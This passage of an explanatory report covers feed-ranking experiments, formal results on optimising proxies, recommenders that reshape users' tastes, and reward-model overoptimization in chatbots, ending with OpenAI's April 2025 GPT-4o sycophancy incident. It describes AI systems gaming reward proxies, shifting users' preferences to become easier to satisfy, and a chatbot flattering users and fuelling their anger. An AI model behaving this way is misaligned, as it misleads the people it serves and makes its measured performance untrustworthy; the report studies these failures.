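When those users switched to the algorithm, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25.2 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

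The researchers found that changes in the accounts people followed probably explain the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. These users kept following the activists after returning to a chronological feed, so they still saw their posts. This could explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect on attitudes. It also means that the chronological baseline in the Twitter audit partly reflected earlier engagement ranking, so the audit may have understated the ranking's effects.

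The quarter of users who had chosen the chronological feed were probably unusual and may have reacted to the algorithm more strongly than others would. Their results still bear on whether engagement reflects what people value, because they used X more with the algorithm on but their reported well-being did not measurably change.

### Re-ranking posts inside the feed

Turning an algorithm off changes many things at once, including the topics, accounts and tone in a feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content and left the rest of the feed as X had ranked it. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a large language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence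 and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as polarising.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds. Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported about 5 points less anger (out of 100) when they saw fewer such posts and about 5 points more when they saw more. The emotional effects had faded by the end of the experiment.

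Engagement did not change significantly, but this is weak evidence that a platform could show fewer polarising posts without losing engagement. Participants shown fewer polarising posts liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the comparison group. A company would take a 16 per cent fall in likes seriously. In a study of this size, such a difference could easily be due to chance, but the study could also easily have missed a real effect.

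*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had enough participants to measure much smaller effects. The experiment covered 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Each participant either kept the platforms' own rankings or received one of five alternatives on all three sites.

Two of the alternatives reordered posts using software that Google had trained to score them for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The first used the average score, and the second also subtracted scores for insults, moral outrage and similar features. The third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable. The last added news that matched the user's interests, drawn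 from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

When the results of all five alternatives were combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Individually, added news and the ranking that also pushed insults and outrage down had clear effects, reducing polarisation by 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

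The 2020 results are compatible with an effect this small, because the experiments could have missed it. If researchers randomly divide 23,000 people into two equal groups, chance alone will produce differences of up to about 0.026 standard deviations in 19 cases out of 20. Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes a study more precise, but not necessarily precise enough to detect an effect of this size.

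The new rankings reduced active use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that at least one platform could benefit society more without losing engagement. The result for X suggests this, but the extension worked only on desktop computers. People may have used X more there and less on their phones, where most social media use takes place.

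Users' experience of the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that people find negative news and posts that contradict their beliefs unpleasant. These posts also replaced or diluted content from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The added news made people less hostile to their opponents but less happy with their feeds, so a company that judged it by user satisfaction alone would have rejected it.

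### Ranking by other signals

Most large platforms already mix engagement with other signals. In simplified form,

score = a × predicted engagement + b × predicted survey answer + c × quality + d × approval across groups

The company chooses the weights a, b, c and d. Asking people how satisfied they are with the platform would be a simpler way to test each version of the formula, but their answers hardly change. Even Facebook's switch to ranking by interactions in 2018 raised the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction by only 0.5 per cent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Companies therefore look for signals attached to single posts.

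#### Predicted survey answers

A platform can show a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" to a small random sample of people who see a post. It can then train a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would answer about every other post. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already doing this.

One platform reported that the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. At that correlation, a post predicted to be two standard deviations above average will, on average, be rated only 0.4 standard deviations above. This is regressional failure, and a platform that gives such predictions heavy weight will often promote posts that people don't much value.

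Surveys can still improve a feed. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent in a 15-day test. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models coincided with higher long-term retention, while others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

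Because the platform picks respondents at random, a publisher can't send its supporters to fill in the survey. It can more easily influence the prediction, which relies partly on engagement. A publisher that learned which kinds of comments or shares tend to accompany good survey answers could try to provoke more of those comments or shares.

The company also controls the wording of the survey questions. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey made it look as if users had chosen what the company had already decided.

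#### Quality ratings

A quality rating gives a post or publisher the same score for every viewer. Paid raters may assign the score by following written guidelines, or software may learn to imitate the raters. Some ratings use simple rules, such as checking whether a website that is popular on Facebook also attracts visitors from elsewhere.

The best public evidence that a signal other than engagement improves retention comes from these quality ratings. Facebook removed many of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, from some users' rankings. After a month, these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of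 a comparison group. In both cases, a test of the usual week or two would have favoured the feed that did worse in the long run.

These results also weaken the claim that ranking for engagement gives people what they want because it beats a chronological feed. Engagement ranking may beat a chronological feed and still do worse than a ranking that gives some weight to quality.

Publishers can imitate whatever raters or software check, for example by copying a newspaper's sober style without doing any reporting. Facebook has also rated websites by their position in the network of links, a measure that can be manipulated in the same ways as PageRank. Using several ratings makes manipulation harder, since a site that buys links must also fool the raters.

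#### Approval across political divides

Posts that appeal to only one side can get a lot of engagement. A bridging ranking instead favours posts that people on both sides approve of. One simple way to score a post is to multiply the two sides' approval rates.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the right | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 0.04 |
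| Report on local hospitals | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 0.18 |

If the two sides are the same size, the posts get the same number of approvals, but the report on hospitals has more than four times the bridging score. Twitter used a more elaborate version for notes that users write to correct misleading tweets. This version identified the main division among people who had rated the notes on a tweet and prioritised notes supported by both sides. The company's researchers reported that people found these notes more helpful and better at correcting false information.

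The evidence for whole feeds is weaker. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the ranking that favoured posts with appeal to both parties had no clear effect of its own on polarisation. It reduced time spent on X but made no significant difference to time spent on Facebook or Reddit. The ranking relied on a language model's predictions of how average Republicans and Democrats would react, and one based on real people's reactions might do better or worse.

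Campaigners could game real reactions by running accounts that pose as members of the other side and approve of the campaign's posts. They could game a model's guess more easily, by adding a few conciliatory phrases to an attack. Even when nobody cheats, bridging may rank a true report that embarrasses one party below something bland, because the report gets little approval from that party's supporters.

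#### User controls

Platforms could let people directly state what they want, with buttons to block an account, see less of a topic or choose a chronological feed. These controls take effect at once, and a company can also train a model on how people use them to predict which posts other users would reject.

On most platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of users ever used controls other than the button to follow an account. Making a control more visible can raise its use by as much as ten times. People's choices also depend heavily on the default. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so. When the company hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Changing the default alone made the apparent preference for hidden like counts about fifty times as common,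 which is a problem for anyone who treats behaviour as a direct record of preference.

When people do use a feed's controls, their clicks are informative. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small cross that removes a post from the feed to predict which posts people would dislike. When it added this prediction to its ranking, the "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3 per cent and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues don't report what happened to retention. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a trial by academics and Meta in which volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to their feedback for several months.

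User controls are open to abuse because anyone can use them. A 2019 study found that Twitter users reported tweets and accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms limit how much one person's reports count, or give each user a trust score based on past behaviour. These measures help against crude campaigns, but a patient group could report accurately for months to earn trust, then use that trust to bury posts.

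## Formal results on optimising a proxy, 2018–2026

A platform that ranks by surveys, quality ratings or user controls is still optimising a proxy, and experiments can compare only a few rankings at a time. Mathematical models show more generally when optimising a proxy leads to worse results on the goal. If a proxy is the goal plus an independent error, and the goal and error both follow bell curves, selecting for higher scores always raises the expected value of the goal, though by less than the score rises. The outcome can be much worse if the proxy leaves out something people value, if a few items have enormous errors, or if people change in response to the ranking.

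### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who values several attributes but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. In their example, the designers of a recommender value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

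An example with two attributes, revenue (r) and well-being (w), is enough to show what happens. Neither can fall below zero, and the designers value their sum, r + w. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the platform can only reach combinations where r² + w² is at most 100. It starts with revenue of 2.8 and well-being of 9.6, then optimises revenue alone.

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
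|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the first step in the table, the platform gains 3.2 points of revenue and loses 1.6 points of well-being, so the total rises. Between 8 and 9.6, it gains 1.6 points of revenue but loses 3.2 of well-being. Revenue rises throughout, so revenue alone doesn't show when the total starts to fall.

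Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any number of attributes. It assumes that more of each attribute is better, that a shared limit forces trade-offs between them, and that the machine raises the proxy as high as possible. It also assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, for any level of value, however low, optimising the proxy ends at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the machine raises it.

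In the table the damage stops at 10, because well-being can't go below zero. If it can, and w = 10 − r²/20, the total is highest at r = 10, where it is 15. It falls to 10 at r = 20, to −5 at r = 30 and to −30 at r = 40. The loss grows because each extra point of revenue reduces well-being by more than the one before. If every point of revenue reduced well-being by half a point, the total would keep rising and the incomplete proxy would do no harm. So a critic of a metric has to show both that it omits something and that each further step of neglect does more harm than the last.

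The theorem describes the end of the process, not how soon the total starts to fall. Its assumption of a shared limit may also fail outside the model. When Chicago attached penalties to reading and mathematics scores, science scores rose too, probably because teachers and pupils worked harder overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use an invented recommender, so their numbers are not evidence that a real platform has reached the point where the trade-off becomes harmful.

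A proxy can also fail by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a learner whose proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate stage on the way to the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, but the learner must then wait 100 steps before it can earn more, so it averages about 10 points a step. If the proxy also gives 50 points, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the learner scores highest on the proxy by staying there for ever. The proof covers one stylised example, so it shows that a small error of this kind can make a proxy fail, but not that it usually does.

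### How rare errors take over

Noise alone is fairly harmless if it follows a bell curve, but it can undo the benefit of selection if extreme errors are common enough. Suppose half of a site's articles have a quality of 10 and half have a quality of 0. The site scores each article by its quality plus a random error and keeps those above a minimum score. The table compares two kinds of error. One follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The other is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³.

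| Minimum score | Good articles among those kept: bell-curve error | Good articles among those kept: heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 58% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 51% |

The second error is usually tiny, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The score has a correlation of 0.985 with quality, compared with 0.71 for the score with the bell-curve error. Correlation is the usual standard, and by that standard it is a much better proxy, yet strict selection makes it almost useless. To score 100, a bad article needs an error of 100 and a good one needs an error of 90. On a bell curve, an error of 90 is many billions of times as likely as an error of 100. With the second kind of error, it is only 1.37 times as likely, so nearly all the articles that pass do so because of a large error that has little to do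 with their quality.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The harm depends on how selective the site is. A minimum score of 100 keeps about one article in 840,000, so an editor with a few hundred articles would rarely notice the problem, while a program that searches a billion might.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful, meaning worse than milder selection. If the goal has an upper limit and the proxy's error has an exponential tail, the goal's expected value rises and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, the expected value rises, then falls sharply back to where it was before any selection. It can fall without limit only if the error depends on the goal,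 for instance because the worst items have the most extreme errors. That is plausible for clickbait, where the emptiest articles may have the most exaggerated headlines.

The same paper gives a rough limit for power-law errors. With a correlation ρ between proxy and goal, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

For a correlation of 0.9 this is about half of them, and for 0.99 it is 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for a goal with an upper limit. In another of the paper's examples the goal had a power-law tail too, and harm appeared only when about one candidate in four million was selected. A correlation from ordinary data is therefore not enough to determine how far it is safe to optimise, because that also depends on how the goal and the error behave at the extremes, where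 data are scarcest.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version for independent errors. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, raising the minimum score raises the expected value of the goal without limit. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, that expected value returns to its original average as the minimum score rises.

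They then ask whether a common precaution in training language models prevents this. Developers often train a model to raise its score from a reward model, which predicts human approval, and subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Developers hope that a model kept close to the original will produce outputs that the reward model can score reliably.

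When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach a high average score while barely changing its answers. If scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, one answer in a billion billion scores above a million. Training that raises that share to one in 100,000 increases the average score by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003. The model answers as before 99,999 times in 100,000, so its answers are on average no better. With light-tailed errors, a small divergence allows only a small rise in the score.

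Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret for one of the two models, but still consistent with a light tail. They also searched for high-scoring text and found no extreme scores. These results are reassuring about the two models, although light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The favourable theorem also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice.

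These papers include no comparable check for a deployed feed. Facebook's ranking gave a few posts millions of times as many points as a typical one, which should worry an engineer. But some of those posts may have been genuinely popular, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine how heavy the tail of the error was.

### A user with two minds

The models described so far treat the gap between proxy and goal as given. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, derive the gap from the behaviour of users who watch more than they would like. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and may refill it, although the guest would rather have it taken away.

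Each user in the model has a reflective self, whose welfare counts, and an impulsive self. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gains nothing more, but it can't always leave. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one. If an item is worth v while the interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, the averages for a visit are

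items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The impulsive self adds to the first total and subtracts from the second. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
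| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that sees visits lengthen from five items to ten can't tell whether it has doubled its users' welfare or destroyed it. If it makes the content slightly more tempting than in the last row, the user's reflective self expects a loss and stops visiting. Engagement, which had risen steadily until then, drops from ten items to none.

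In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users leave a platform only when a visit has negative value for them, so a platform that maximises engagement by temptation alone can keep its users while giving them no benefit. This weakens the argument that people who dislike a feed will leave it. The platform doesn't need bad motives, because the model assumes that it wants to make users happy and takes long visits as evidence that they are.

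If tempting items are also more valuable to the reflective self, making content more tempting can at first raise both engagement and welfare, before the two diverge. The theory assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will turn out. Someone who underestimates their own impulsiveness might keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. The Twitter audit, which found that engagement ranking showed readers political tweets they did not want, fits the model but doesn't measure p, q or welfare.

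### Creators who choose both quality and clickbait

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to be recommended and choose how much quality and how much clickbait, or other gaming, to put into each item. Both raise engagement, but clickbait takes less effort. Readers like quality and dislike clickbait, and they refuse an item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those readers would accept.

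A creator therefore adds as much clickbait as readers will accept, and can add more only by also improving the item. If readers are similar, better items then have at least as much clickbait as worse ones. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data on tweets from 1,730 Twitter users, using likes as a measure of quality and an angry tone as a measure of clickbait. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This only slightly supports the model, because likes are a poor measure of quality when anger itself may attract them.

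In their model, quality can fall when clickbait becomes more expensive. Suppose a creator will spend 60 on an item, a unit of quality costs 1, and readers accept one unit of clickbait for each unit of quality. If clickbait is free, the creator buys 60 units of quality and adds 60 of clickbait. If each unit of clickbait costs 0.5, the creator spends 40 on 40 units of quality and 20 on 40 units of clickbait. Clickbait is still the cheaper way to gain engagement, so the creator keeps using it and has less left to spend on quality.

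Readers gain nothing from the better article in this example, because its extra clickbait cancels its extra quality. The proof also assumes that all readers tolerate clickbait equally. Immorlica and colleagues assume that readers can judge an item before consuming it, but clickbait often works because readers can't judge it in advance.

They also find that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality when readers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. Creators then aim at separate groups, and since each can win only a small audience, they invest little. In one case with ten types of reader, the average quality consumed is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. With identical readers, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

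Engagement ranking can leave readers worse off than random recommendations. Suppose readers get some value even from an item made with no effort. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to add clickbait, so readers keep that small benefit. Under engagement ranking, creators compete by adding clickbait until much or all of the benefit is gone. This result always holds when readers are identical, but with two types of reader, either system can be better for them. An ordinary A/B test would miss these effects because creators write for the whole site.

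### Learners that change their users

A recommender can also raise its score by changing its audience. Suppose it correctly predicts 90 per cent of clicks by 100 football fans and 50 per cent of clicks by 100 readers with broad tastes, so its overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If 80 of the broad readers leave, accuracy rises to 83 per cent, even though the system's predictions are no better for any reader.

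*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will improve its results by changing its audience. A system that learns only from its immediate results isn't rewarded for driving readers away, because the benefit comes later. But engineers sometimes add an outer loop that trains many versions at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Versions that happen to make their users more predictable are then more likely to be copied.

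Readers of a simulated news site were programmed to become more interested in the topics they saw, and to use the site more or less depending on how well the top article suited them. Adding the outer loop to the training made predictions improve faster, and it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Above 60 per cent accuracy, systems with the outer loop changed their audience more than equally accurate systems without it. Because the simulation already assumed that recommendations change readers, the experiment tested only whether the training method made the change larger.

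They tried to remove the advantage by moving each version between separate copies of the audience, so that it would not benefit from users it had changed. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the simulated news site.

A recommender can learn to shift users' tastes without an outer loop if engineers explicitly train it for long-run engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. The recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed those tastes towards a single point where users were easier to satisfy. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, so a short horizon does not fully prevent these shifts.

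Carroll and colleagues propose predicting such shifts from past records before launching a new system. They compare the predicted tastes with those users would develop under random recommendations, and penalise the recommender for items that would appeal only to the altered tastes. By their measure, the long-run recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-run one, which did 40 per cent worse than the one with the penalty. The penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as a listener coming to love jazz because the system introduced it.

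*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a recommender whose designers use a metric that assumes a user's original tastes are ten times stronger than they are, and so underestimate how easily past content changes those tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the metric still has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the setting that scores highest on the metric gives a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting gives 56,539.

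Real users change in response to what platforms show them. In experiments, people learned to ignore Google's advertisements after seeing many poor ones, and X's algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists. The experiments didn't test whether a recommender gained from such changes, or whether training had selected it because it caused them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurred in practice.

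### Safeguards and what they cost

Adding metrics can make a proxy more complete, but each one costs money to collect, and anything still missing remains at risk. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example with four attributes, optimising any two of them eventually lowers the total. Averaging several metrics reduces ordinary noise. The average of four equally noisy metrics with independent errors is half as noisy as each metric alone. But a freak error of 100 in one metric still adds 25 to the average.

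A cap on scores deals with freak errors more directly. If the site with heavy-tailed errors treats every score above 20 as 20 and chooses at random among the articles that reach the cap, 89 per cent of its choices will be good, however many articles it searches. But it can no longer tell excellent articles from good ones above the cap.

Secrecy makes a metric harder to game, since publishers have to work out what it rewards. In the creators' model that is a disadvantage, because the work takes effort away from quality, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their formulas. Applying that advice would be a mistake where the audience can't recognise the gaming, such as when a teacher drills pupils for a predictable exam. Changing the metric regularly, as exam boards do with fresh questions, makes old tricks less useful, but it also makes results harder to compare from year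 to year and means honest publishers have to keep finding out what the platform wants.

Another approach is to optimise less. A quantiliser ranks the options by the proxy but picks at random from, say, the best tenth instead of taking the top one. No option is then more than ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random choice from all the options, so the average harm is at most ten times as large. If one of an editor's 1,000 draft headlines is libellous, a random choice has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it and the quantiliser at most 1 per cent. An editor who always takes the top headline is certain to pick the libellous one if it ranks first.

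The guarantee depends on the quality of the ordinary options. If most drafts are misleading, the quantiliser will probably choose a misleading one. The quantiliser also gives up gains when the proxy is sound. If the proxy's error follows a bell curve and varies as much as the goal, choosing from the top tenth instead of the top hundredth lowers the average goal value by about a third. The KL penalty also keeps behaviour close to the ordinary, but it limits only the average departure, so it allows the rare, extreme departures that score highly when errors are heavy-tailed.

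Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the machine to change anything the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But someone has to know which attributes to hold constant, and the rule blocks beneficial trade-offs as well as harmful ones. In the two-attribute example, the platform would stay at 2.8 and 9.6 instead of reaching the better balance of 7.07 for each.

Their other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each review, people reward the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, they would reward revenue until it reached about 7 and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome at every step if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly between reviews. Without the first condition, the machine could sacrifice a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the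 option with the best worst case is to switch it off at once. The second condition is hard to meet for a feed that can change what millions of people see within hours, because reviewers may need months to find out how users' well-being has changed.

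## Chatbots trained on users' approval, 2022–2026

Chatbot developers collect people's judgements of a sample of answers and train a second model to predict how people would judge other answers, so that the chatbot can learn from far more answers than people could read. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a better proxy than clicks, because people read the answers before they judge them. But the second model can mispredict what people will approve of, and people can approve of answers that are bad for them.

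### From comparisons to a reward model

The developer starts with a language model that can continue a piece of text, and trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes several answers to the same question, and people say which of two they prefer. From these comparisons a reward model learns to give every answer a score r, such that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r of A − r of B)))

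This applies the click ranker's formula to the difference between two scores. If 73 people in 100 prefer A to B, A's score should be 1 point higher than B's, and if 88 do, it should be 2 points higher.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can instead use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the chatbot unchanged, has it write n answers to each question, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Both methods optimise for the approval that the reward model predicts.

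### How far a reward model can be trusted

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens to real approval as predicted approval rises. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers replaced them with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings) and treated its scores as real approval. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

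The predicted score kept rising. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The divergence itself is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values (α = 1, β = 0.25) and assumes that the predicted score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

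| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the predicted score would continue to 60,000 answers and lose a third of the real gain. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found it still accurate.

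"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" explains the two parts of the formula with Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Noise in the reward model makes the true score rise more slowly than the predicted one from the start, which is regressional failure. The later fall in the true score is mostly extremal failure, because the selected answers look less and less like those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to answers that are far too long.

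Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty on KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score a model reached at a given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

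*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews later studies that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Aouad and colleagues also worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had left unclear. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and recorded the highest true score that each could reach. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that rule held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would raise the gain by only 41 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better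 established than the exact formula. Their theory also implies that the distance a developer lets the chatbot move from the original model should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

In both studies, the true score came from another model, so the experiments show how well a small reward model copies the judgements of a large one. If people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, more comparisons will only train the reward model to copy that preference more exactly.

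### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 500 million weekly users. That month, an update to its GPT-4o model made it markedly sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. OpenAI explained what had happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which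 had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small shift in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer beat an honest one. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. The honest answer scores 6 on the main signal and 3 on users' thumbs-up data, while the flattering answer scores 4 and 8. If the thumbs-up data count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 5.4 to 4.8. If they count for two-fifths, the flattering answer wins by 5.6 to 4.8. OpenAI did not publish its real weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment in which it removed only the new signal, so the thumbs-up data are a likely but unproven cause.

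Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the model. OpenAI therefore judged the update partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win, as YouTube had done with watch time in its own tests.

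OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more worried about a change in tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed a few people's impressions against good numbers and launched the update because users in the test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

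Users then found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes. OpenAI itself reported more serious faults, saying the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users.

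OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is staff's impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- let volunteers try some updates early;
- tell users about small updates too, including their known limitations.

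In its first post, OpenAI had said it focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The rule on blocking launches addresses the failure more directly, because OpenAI had the warning before the launch and gave more weight to the numbers. But the company still decides for itself when an impression is strong enough to stop a launch.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

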